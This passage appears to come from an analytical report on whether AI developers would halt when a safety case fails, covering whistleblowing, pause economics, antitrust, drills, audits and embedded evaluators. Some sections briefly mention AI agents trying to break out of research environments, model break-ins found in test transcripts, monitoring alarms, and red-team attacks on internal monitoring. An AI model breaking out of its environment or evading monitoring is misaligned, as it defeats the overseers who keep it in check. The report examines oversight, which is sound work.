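These findings come from studies of fraud, which is illegal and usually leaves financial records. A failed safety case may involve no crime, and experts may disagree about what the test results mean. An employee of an AI developer would therefore probably find it harder to prove the failure to an outsider, and such failures may be exposed less often than fraud.

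In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed more than a million internal reports from US public companies that used the reporting service NAVEX, which AIWI says Anthropic also uses. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting, a typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

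Well-run companies may both encourage staff to speak up and break the law less often, so the reports did not necessarily prevent the lawsuits. The number of reports would still be informative to an outsider who only wants to know which companies are well run. But its link with lawsuits is quite weak. A company that would otherwise have faced 100 lawsuits would face about 93, so an outsider can learn little about any one company from report volume alone.

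The study explains why an unused channel is not reassuring. Two developers might each have 20 employees a year who see something seriously wrong. If half of them report it at the first developer but only one in 20 does at the second, the first receives ten reports and the second receives one. The second looks ten times safer, but its leaders never hear about 19 of the 20 problems.

Known incidents offer a check on whistleblower channels. OpenAI, for example, could disclose whether anyone used the Integrity Line, its anonymous hotline, in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. If nobody did, staff may have missed the danger or thought ordinary messages were enough. If somebody did, how the compliance team handled the report would be a greater concern.

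### What AI insiders have disclosed

Specific claims that others can check are the most useful. Kokotajlo's account of the Indian test is an example, because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, which is a reason for some caution, but Fortune's sources supported his complaint about computing power.

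Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted a lot of attention but is less informative about halts. Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He had come to believe that no company could build powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

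Someone with that view might well leave any company racing to build superintelligence, even one that would halt when a safety case failed. In those accounts, he also didn't describe managers overruling any test result. His resignation therefore has a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1. His more relevant claim is that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Leaders who reason the same way would find it hard to halt.

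Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His statement is believable because he still works there and gains nothing obvious by making it. If he is right, Anthropic will need new ideas to make a sound safety case for such a system, and its willingness to stop will matter a great deal, but his statement does not show whether it would stop.

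It is a good sign that Hubinger could write this openly. But Anthropic's chief executive has also warned about catastrophic risks, so Hubinger was not contradicting the company's message about them. Anthropic's response to an employee who publicly disputed the safety case for a specific model in the week of its launch would be a better test of how much dissent it tolerates.

The largest public statement by insiders is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. One version has 1,171 signatories, and the version reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* has 1,224. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. As Mowshowitz notes, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

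Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so it was not the staff revolt it is sometimes taken for. A developer that would never halt alone could still support a coordinated slowdown that also bound its rivals. The signatories write that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, goes further in a personal comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

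That is direct, discouraging testimony on the question, but Gao was writing about slowing the race as a whole. A company unwilling to leave the race for a year might still delay one model by a month, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did later in 2026.

Employees who leave and employees who stay both give a skewed picture. People who resign in protest are usually the most worried, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Those who stay know more about current decisions, but they hold stock and have already decided the company is acceptable to work for. If ten people out of 2,000 resign over safety, the other 1,990 may disagree with them, or may share their fears but be staying until their shares vest.

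### Asking the staff

An anonymous survey would reach people who neither resign nor sign letters, but there is little public evidence from such surveys. AIWI reports evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust" their companies' whistleblowing policies. This is plausible but hard to weigh without knowing how many people were asked, where they worked and what share replied.

A survey's response rate matters a lot. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 employees whether it would halt if a safety case failed, and 80% of those who reply say yes. If only 200 reply, that is 160 people, and the share of all employees who would say yes could be anywhere from 16% (if all the others would say no) to 96% (if they would all say yes). If 900 reply, the range narrows to 72% to 82%.

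A survey would do better to ask about a specific case than to ask "Would a halt happen here?", which invites loyal employees to express general faith in their leaders. For example, it could describe an ambiguous test result a week before the launch of the company's most important model and ask how likely a three-month delay would be. The survey should report separate results for people who have raised a serious concern, because they have seen how the company responds. An outside organisation should run it so that staff can trust its anonymity. That organisation could also interview everyone who leaves, including people who found a better job, which would correct some of the bias in public resignations.

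Even if employees answer honestly, a survey measures only what they believe. Most of them have never seen their leaders face a warning that would hurt the company to act on, and they may be guessing from the same public statements as everyone else. Their answers would be most useful if they differed sharply from the company's account, or if confidence fell suddenly after an incident.

Figures from the reporting channels would show more about how a developer behaves. It could publish how many serious safety reports it received, how long it took to resolve them, and how many led it to delay or change something. It could also disclose how many of the people who reported by name still worked there a year later. If ten reports led to two delayed launches, that would be quite strong evidence that warnings can change decisions, especially if an outsider had checked the files. If none of the ten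 changed anything, they might all have been mistaken, so the outsider would need to read reports that led to no change as well.

From 2027, California's SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual report with anonymised information about the warnings from AI employees that the office has received and reviewed. If the first report contains no warnings, that could be because the companies are safe, or because few employees qualify for protection and even fewer trust it.

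## Commercial pressure and the price of a pause

Even when an employee's warning reaches the chief executive, the company has to give something up to act on it. A simple way to judge how likely it is to act is to ask when a developer that cared only about profit would halt. Real leaders may care about other things too, and the calculation shows how much lost profit those other motives would have to outweigh.

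### When halting pays

A profit-seeking developer halts if the loss it expects to bear itself by going on exceeds what it would lose by stopping:

p × s × H > R + L

Here p is the probability that continuing leads to an accident that a halt would have prevented. H is the total harm from that accident, and s is the share of the harm the developer bears through damages, fines and lost customers. R is the revenue lost during the halt, minus any costs saved, and L is the value of the lead lost to competitors.

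Suppose a warning suggests a 5% chance of an accident that would do $200 billion of harm. A three-month halt would cost the developer $6 billion in sales but save $3 billion in computing, so R is $3 billion. Its nearest rival is far behind, so L is $1 billion. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, its expected loss from continuing would be $10 billion, which is more than R and L combined, so it would halt. These figures are invented, and the table shows how the outcome changes with different ones.

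| Situation | Expected own loss from going on | Cost of halting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm, no close rival, flexible computing bills | $10 billion | $4 billion | Halts |
| Others bear three-quarters of the harm | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | Goes on |
| A close rival raises the value of the lead to $8 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion | Goes on |
| Fixed computing bills, so halting saves nothing | $10 billion | $7 billion | Halts |
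| All three changes together | $2.5 billion | $14 billion | Goes on |

Halting does not save a developer money on bills it must pay either way. These bills are not in themselves a reason to continue, but a developer with large bills and no sales may run out of cash.

In the most favourable case, the developer halts if the chance of an accident is above 2%, but with all three changes it halts only above 28%. A safety case can fail when the chance of an accident is much lower than 28%, because it fails as soon as a claim it depends on loses its support. A developer that followed only this calculation would therefore often carry on after a safety case failed.

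A halt also prevents less harm, and p is smaller, if a careless rival would probably cause a similar accident anyway. The rival's accident could still hurt the developer that halted. Anthropic told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

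### What Anthropic and OpenAI have at stake

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 allows rough estimates of some of these terms. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and $33.24 billion in the first nine months, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). That leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter, or $1.3 billion a week.

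Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts Anthropic's computing commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, which it owes whatever happens to its business. The Wall Street Journal's figure, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with about $67 billion of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. From December, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, about $3.1 billion a month to rent computing capacity, more than half of its monthly revenue in the third quarter.

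Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, so a halt would cut its income while many of its costs stayed the same. The company warned that growing more slowly than it expects could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Anthropic could easily afford a short halt. Mowshowitz reports that it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It raised roughly $107 billion more in November through its share offering and a private sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Losing every sale for six weeks would cost about $8 billion, or 6% of what it held in June. Most halts would cost far less, since a company that delays a new model keeps selling its old ones.

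Losing its lead would probably cost a developer more than the sales it lost during a pause. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Its customers can also leave easily. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*).

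Customers of a developer that paused could switch to a rival, because by Amodei's estimate the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was delaying its next training run.

Anthropic's revenue growth allows a rough estimate of what a pause would cost. Revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters. If growth continued at that rate and a six-week pause set all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any given date would be about 16% lower, or some $2.7 billion a quarter. The true cost is probably smaller, because not all growth comes from new models and growth this fast cannot last. However, investors are paying for growth that has not happened yet. The share offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so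 a loss of confidence that lowered the valuation by even 1% would wipe out $15 billion, nearly a full quarter's revenue.

OpenAI is still a private company and discloses much less. In March 2026 it said it was taking in about $2 billion a month, and around that time investors valued it at $852 billion (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had about $1.4 trillion in computing commitments over eight years. By February 2026, CNBC was reporting that OpenAI had given investors a computing spending target of roughly $600 billion by 2030. Even the lower figure averages about $120 billion a year, five times the company's revenue at the March rate. But the change suggests that OpenAI could revise some of the original sum, and only the part it cannot revise makes a pause more expensive.

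### What a prospectus can prove

Anthropic warned investors that being careful "could slow our capability gains" if competitors did not take the same precautions, Yeni Şafak reports. The company also said it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. A developer that would never withdraw a model might include the same sentence about withdrawal. Because misleading investors is illegal, the prospectus is good evidence of how much a halt would cost Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that the company would accept that cost.

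Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it plays down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. This goes slightly too far, since Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had delayed a training run for more than a month. He also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If that is right, a lead will become more valuable as AI takes over more of the research, because each advance will speed up the next. A pause would then set Anthropic back the most when its models are most dangerous.

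### Signs of pressure

The best-known example of commercial pressure on safety work is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. Staff had been invited to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One person told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. The tests found no danger that would have blocked the release.

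In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That could well be true, so the number of days is an imperfect measure of thoroughness. But the company's automation is less helpful to outside testers who have to learn how a new model behaves.

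No executive rejected a warning in either case. But short tests and a shortage of computing power both make warnings less likely. Suppose four weeks of testing had an 80% chance of finding a particular fault, and each week offered the same chance. One week of testing would then have only a 33% chance of finding it. A company could truthfully say that it had never overruled its safety team, even though its launch dates had kept the team from finding much. Anyone assessing a developer should therefore ask who sets the length of the tests and whether they can extend it.

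Companies have also said that competition changed their policies. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one of its executives told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. This is strong evidence because the executive had no obvious reason to exaggerate competitors' influence on a safety policy.

The timing of that change is much weaker evidence. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the newsletter writer itbb points out that Anthropic removed the promise in the month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. But leading developers raise money and launch products so often that almost any decision falls close to one or the other.

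Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the new model was meant as a response to the success of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic said the call for restraint applied to future models that could fully automate AI research. This explanation is consistent with what Amodei had written. It also means the release brought in sales without going against Anthropic's principles, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do when the two conflict.

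Spending on safety is another indicator. Wang and Soni report that safety work used roughly 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in one July week that the company sampled. In the prospectus, Anthropic called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said their returns were unclear. Some safety research needs little computing power, so a low share does not prove neglect, but it does show that Anthropic could have spent much more on safety before it became the company's main expense.

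### A delay and a rising share price

There is also evidence that developers will give up money and time for safety. OpenAI adopted its new security controls in August despite what it called their "great cost and delays". It did not say how much they cost, and a company that wants credit for caution has a reason to stress the expense. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, though he also calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real".

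According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, the day it announced that it had delayed its next model. Investors seemed not to mind the delay. Taken at face value, the rise would mean that pausing is free, or even profitable.

One day's share price cannot show this. The prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces funds that track them to buy the shares. Tech Trenches says this makes it impossible to tell how much of the rise came from Amodei's essay. Rumours had also spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have taken the delay as a sign of an unusually powerful model.

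The shares were also volatile. According to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), they fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $121.04 on 3 December. That is a rise of 64% in about six trading days, or more than 8% a day on average, so a 7% rise was not unusual that week. With Anthropic worth around $1.3 trillion, a 7% rise is also about $90 billion, and it is hard to see how starting one training run six weeks late could create that much value.

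A better test would take many announcements of delays, subtract the movement of similar shares on each day from the developer's own, and check whether the difference was larger than the usual daily noise. There are too few listed AI developers and too few pauses to do this yet. In one contrasting case, AI shares fell sharply in September after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and his rivals agreed, Dagens PS reports. Investors may fear an industry-wide slowdown more than a short delay at one company, but two days of share prices are not enough to establish that either.

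Shareholders cannot directly punish Anthropic's leaders for a pause, since the founders can outvote them. The share price matters to the leaders mainly because it affects their own wealth, their staff's pay and the cost of raising more money.

### What could change the balance

In the last row of the table, making the developer pay for all the harm would raise its expected loss to $10 billion, which is still less than the $14 billion cost of halting. On these figures, restraining the rival would lower that cost to $7 billion, but the developer would halt only if it also had to pay for all the harm.

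Legal liability makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. Its main limit is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who could not pay for all the damage they might do have too little reason to take care. Even a developer worth $1.3 trillion could cover at most 13% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an accident does limited damage but could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk, so the developer would pay for dangerous conduct while it still had the money. Courts would find it hard to estimate how close the accident had come to being a catastrophe.

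Insurers could counter commercial pressure by charging careless developers more, or by refusing to cover a model whose safety case had failed. At present they are mostly avoiding the risk. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new AI-specific policies exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain, which would seem to rule out most advanced models. Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

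An uninsured developer has more reason to halt, because it would bear the loss itself. A cheap policy whose terms didn't depend on safety would weaken that incentive. Good insurance would help because an outsider with money at risk would examine the safety case before an accident and could charge the developer more for ignoring a warning.

Contracts could make a halt cheaper. Customers could agree to stay for a fixed period and to accept an older model and a refund if the developer had to withdraw the current one for safety reasons. Anthropic's large customers, by contrast, can currently leave at will. A developer could also negotiate the right to postpone or resell computing capacity during a halt. That right matters less in a partial halt, because the hardware often has other uses, as it did when OpenAI restricted Astra in August.

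The people who decide whether to pause have a personal financial stake in the decision. Some of Anthropic's co-founders each hold 242 million shares and options, which would be worth up to $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A 7% fall in the share price would cost each of them up to $1.4 billion on paper, including about $280 million on the fifth of their holdings that they have not pledged to charity. Sums this large could influence how even a conscientious person interprets an ambiguous test result.

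A company could reduce the problem by not tying safety staff's bonuses to launch dates and by paying testers the same whether or not a model ships. It is harder to remove the incentive for employees who own shares, since a delay may lower the share price. Making executives wait several years before they can sell would at least mean that harm that emerges later could reduce the value of their shares. Banks have used similar rules since the 2008 financial crisis, deferring bonuses and sometimes reclaiming them after losses or misconduct. If a developer adopted such rules, outsiders could also check for them in its pay contracts.

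### Agreements among rivals

If all the leading developers stopped together, none would lose its lead to another, and halting would cost each little more than lost sales. But agreeing to stop together is risky under competition law. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which made their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

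The plaintiffs rely mainly on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his call for a slower pace and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite the July letter in which AI employees described the pressure against slowing down alone.

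US law requires plaintiffs to show an actual agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. Public praise for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, especially since Anthropic released a new flagship model ten days later.

A real pact would be in more legal danger, even if its members sincerely wanted to prevent accidents. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers could argue that the dangers they face are much greater, but the legal risk would still be considerable.

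Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether they need government permission before working together on safety. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting work on shared safety requirements.

Their positions may be closer than they sound. Amodei also wrote that companies should set voluntary standards while laws are pending, and that only some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Even without an antitrust waiver, rivals can probably defend sharing a method for testing models. An agreement to hold back products until a certain date is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, but this kind of agreement would also do the most to reduce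 the commercial losses from a pause.

A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything. But Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that regulating frontier developers would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports.

None of this prevents a developer from halting alone. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing its own work for safety, so a developer that continued after its safety case failed could not blame antitrust law.

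## Drills, audits and outside investigations

A drill can test how an AI developer would behave by presenting it with a failed safety case and watching what it does. This is more direct than estimating what a halt would cost the developer, which gives only a rough idea of how it would behave. Hospitals and airlines rehearse emergencies, and an AI developer could rehearse a halt in the same way.

### What a drill could test

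Suppose an organiser working for the board plants a fake result in a model's test records two weeks before a launch. The result appears to show that the model can break into a well-defended network, which contradicts the safety case. The engineer who finds it doesn't know it is fake. The organiser records how long the engineer takes to tell someone outside her team, who makes the decision, whether company policy gives that person the power to make it, and whether the launch date moves. The organiser reveals the exercise before anyone tells customers.

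A second exercise would measure how long a developer takes to withdraw a model from every channel through which it is sold. These may include the developer's own app, an interface for other companies' software, and cloud providers that resell the model. If engineers can remove the model from the app in ten minutes and from the interface in an hour, but one reseller needs two days, the full withdrawal takes two days. Engineers could limit the disruption by practising on an old model with few users.

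The withdrawal exercise works even if everyone knows about it in advance, because engineers can't fake a fast shutdown. The planted result has to be a surprise, because a chief executive who knows that a warning is fake loses nothing by ordering a halt. The order would then be almost no evidence that the executive would act on a real warning.

Surprise tests can also reveal failures that ordinary records miss. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' own logs could not have shown these failures, because screeners can only log the weapons they notice.

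Even a surprise drill has to end before the halt becomes expensive. It can show that leaders would stop a launch for a day, but not that they would delay it for three months. Frequent drills might also lead staff to suspect that a real warning is a drill, so a company would need to keep drills fairly rare and insist that staff treat every warning as real until told otherwise.

That makes it hard to prove reliability through drills alone. Suppose a company passes n drills in a row, and each has the same independent chance f of failure. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the solution to

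(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

If a company passes ten drills without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 passes without a failure, or nearly 15 years at four drills a year. A single failed drill, however, gives the company a problem it can start fixing immediately.

### The exercises that companies promised

OpenAI and Anthropic both once included drills in their safety policies. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year and mentioned testing how the company would respond under pressure from its own business and culture. Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised exercises to prepare for emergencies, such as having to pause training when a model reached a threshold or restrict access to a model already in use.

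Anthropic has since dropped its promise to run drills, which is not among the eight governance commitments in version 3.4 of its policy. The company can still run them, and they may well improve its response, but outsiders gain no confidence from a drill unless they learn how it went.

The exercises that companies have disclosed mostly tested their technical defences. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. METR lists a March 2026 exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Such exercises make companies more likely to detect a problem, but neither of these required an executive to decide whether to delay a launch because of a warning.

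### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI published a standing rule for when staff should stop work. Its monitoring system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same procedure as calling for an immediate pause.

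The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools.

This rule is better designed than most written promises to halt. Doubt leads to a pause, so anyone who wants to continue has to show that nothing is wrong. The people on call can act without waiting for an executive with a stake in the launch. The trigger and deadline are precise enough for an auditor to check whether staff followed the rule.

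This rule applies only to alarms, though. A safety case can also fail because of a disputed experiment or a flaw that someone spots in the argument, and neither would set off an alarm. A pause of a few hours also disrupts little, so obeying the rule is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a delay of months.

Staff missed the September deadline by a wide margin, partly because they expected an automatic stop that never happened. A drill could have revealed that misunderstanding with very little effort.

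### Why willingness is not enough

Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, is the standard example of a company that wanted to stop trading and couldn't. On 1 August 2012, it started using new trading software that its staff had installed on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders set off old code that kept trading because it did not register when an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades. It lost over $460 million.

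Knight bore the loss itself, so it had a strong reason to stop the trading. But the Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that the firm had no adequate procedure for responding to such an incident, and staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old code too and increased the losses. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

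The attempted repair is a warning for AI developers, who tend to treat a return to an earlier version as the safe option. An older model may lack a filter that engineers added later, or may depend on software that has since changed. Sincere leaders and a firm pause commitment would not help with either problem. Developers can discover such problems in advance only by practising the rollback.

### Audits of a company's own rules

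An audit covers a longer period than a drill. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside check on its procedures, but it does not require the company to publish the result and sets no consequence for a bad one.

Such a review would have to catch lapses like the one Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters that stop them from helping with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, by which time there had been 133 million of them. An auditor who read only the policy and meeting minutes would have missed this, because finding it meant checking which traffic the filters covered. Annual audits are also slow to find gaps. If a gap opens at a random time between two audits, an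 average of six months will pass before an auditor can notice it.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices in designing such a review: who conducts it, what evidence they see, how they judge compliance, what they publish, when the review takes place, and how the findings affect development and deployment. For each, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. It also describes the drawbacks of reviews, which cost money, can leak secrets and may damage a company's reputation.

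Whether a review leads to a halt depends most on the rules for what happens after a finding. If the review only reports a breach, the people who committed it decide whether to halt. A developer could instead agree in advance to suspend a model after certain findings, such as a missing safeguard, until the reviewer confirms the repair.

Anthropic has a separate process in which outside reviewers assess the quality of the argument in its Risk Reports. The policy requires a full review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic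 says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's, which would give the directors an independent opinion while they can still act on it.

### What completed reviews have found

METR has finished several of these reviews, and one found part of a safety case inadequate. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it.

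METR added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported the conclusion. So the company's argument failed although its conclusion was probably right, and the remedy was a revised report. A halt in May would have made little sense. But if the later evidence had contradicted the conclusion, customers would already have been using the model for about three months on the basis of a bad argument.

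METR had more access for its review of the August report's section on automated research. It spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic could redact confidential material from this review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted parts, but the redactions kept it from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but the same details would show how close the company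 was to its own threshold.

Another review of the August report had much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Mowshowitz summarized the review as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk was low. The veto still makes the review less useful as evidence, because a company with that right can publish the reviews it likes and withhold the others.

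Preparing for outside scrutiny also led Anthropic to a fourth break-in, after it had found three in a July search of its test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had left out. The set contained a break-in from January 2026, which came to light before METR had read anything. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

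### The promise of embedded evaluators

All these reviews began after the events they covered. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, and so could be present when a warning arrives. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators permanently. He wrote that they would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment for his company that day.

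Negotiations over the terms were difficult. Both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

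Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, cannot see what the team learns.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms in this role should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.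 That seems right, because Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation contract if it criticised Anthropic harshly.

METR takes no payment from developers, but they do give it access and free use of their models. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need their money. Its dependence on developers for access could still make it cautious, even if nobody at Anthropic ever threatened to withdraw that access.

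### OpenAI's narrower version

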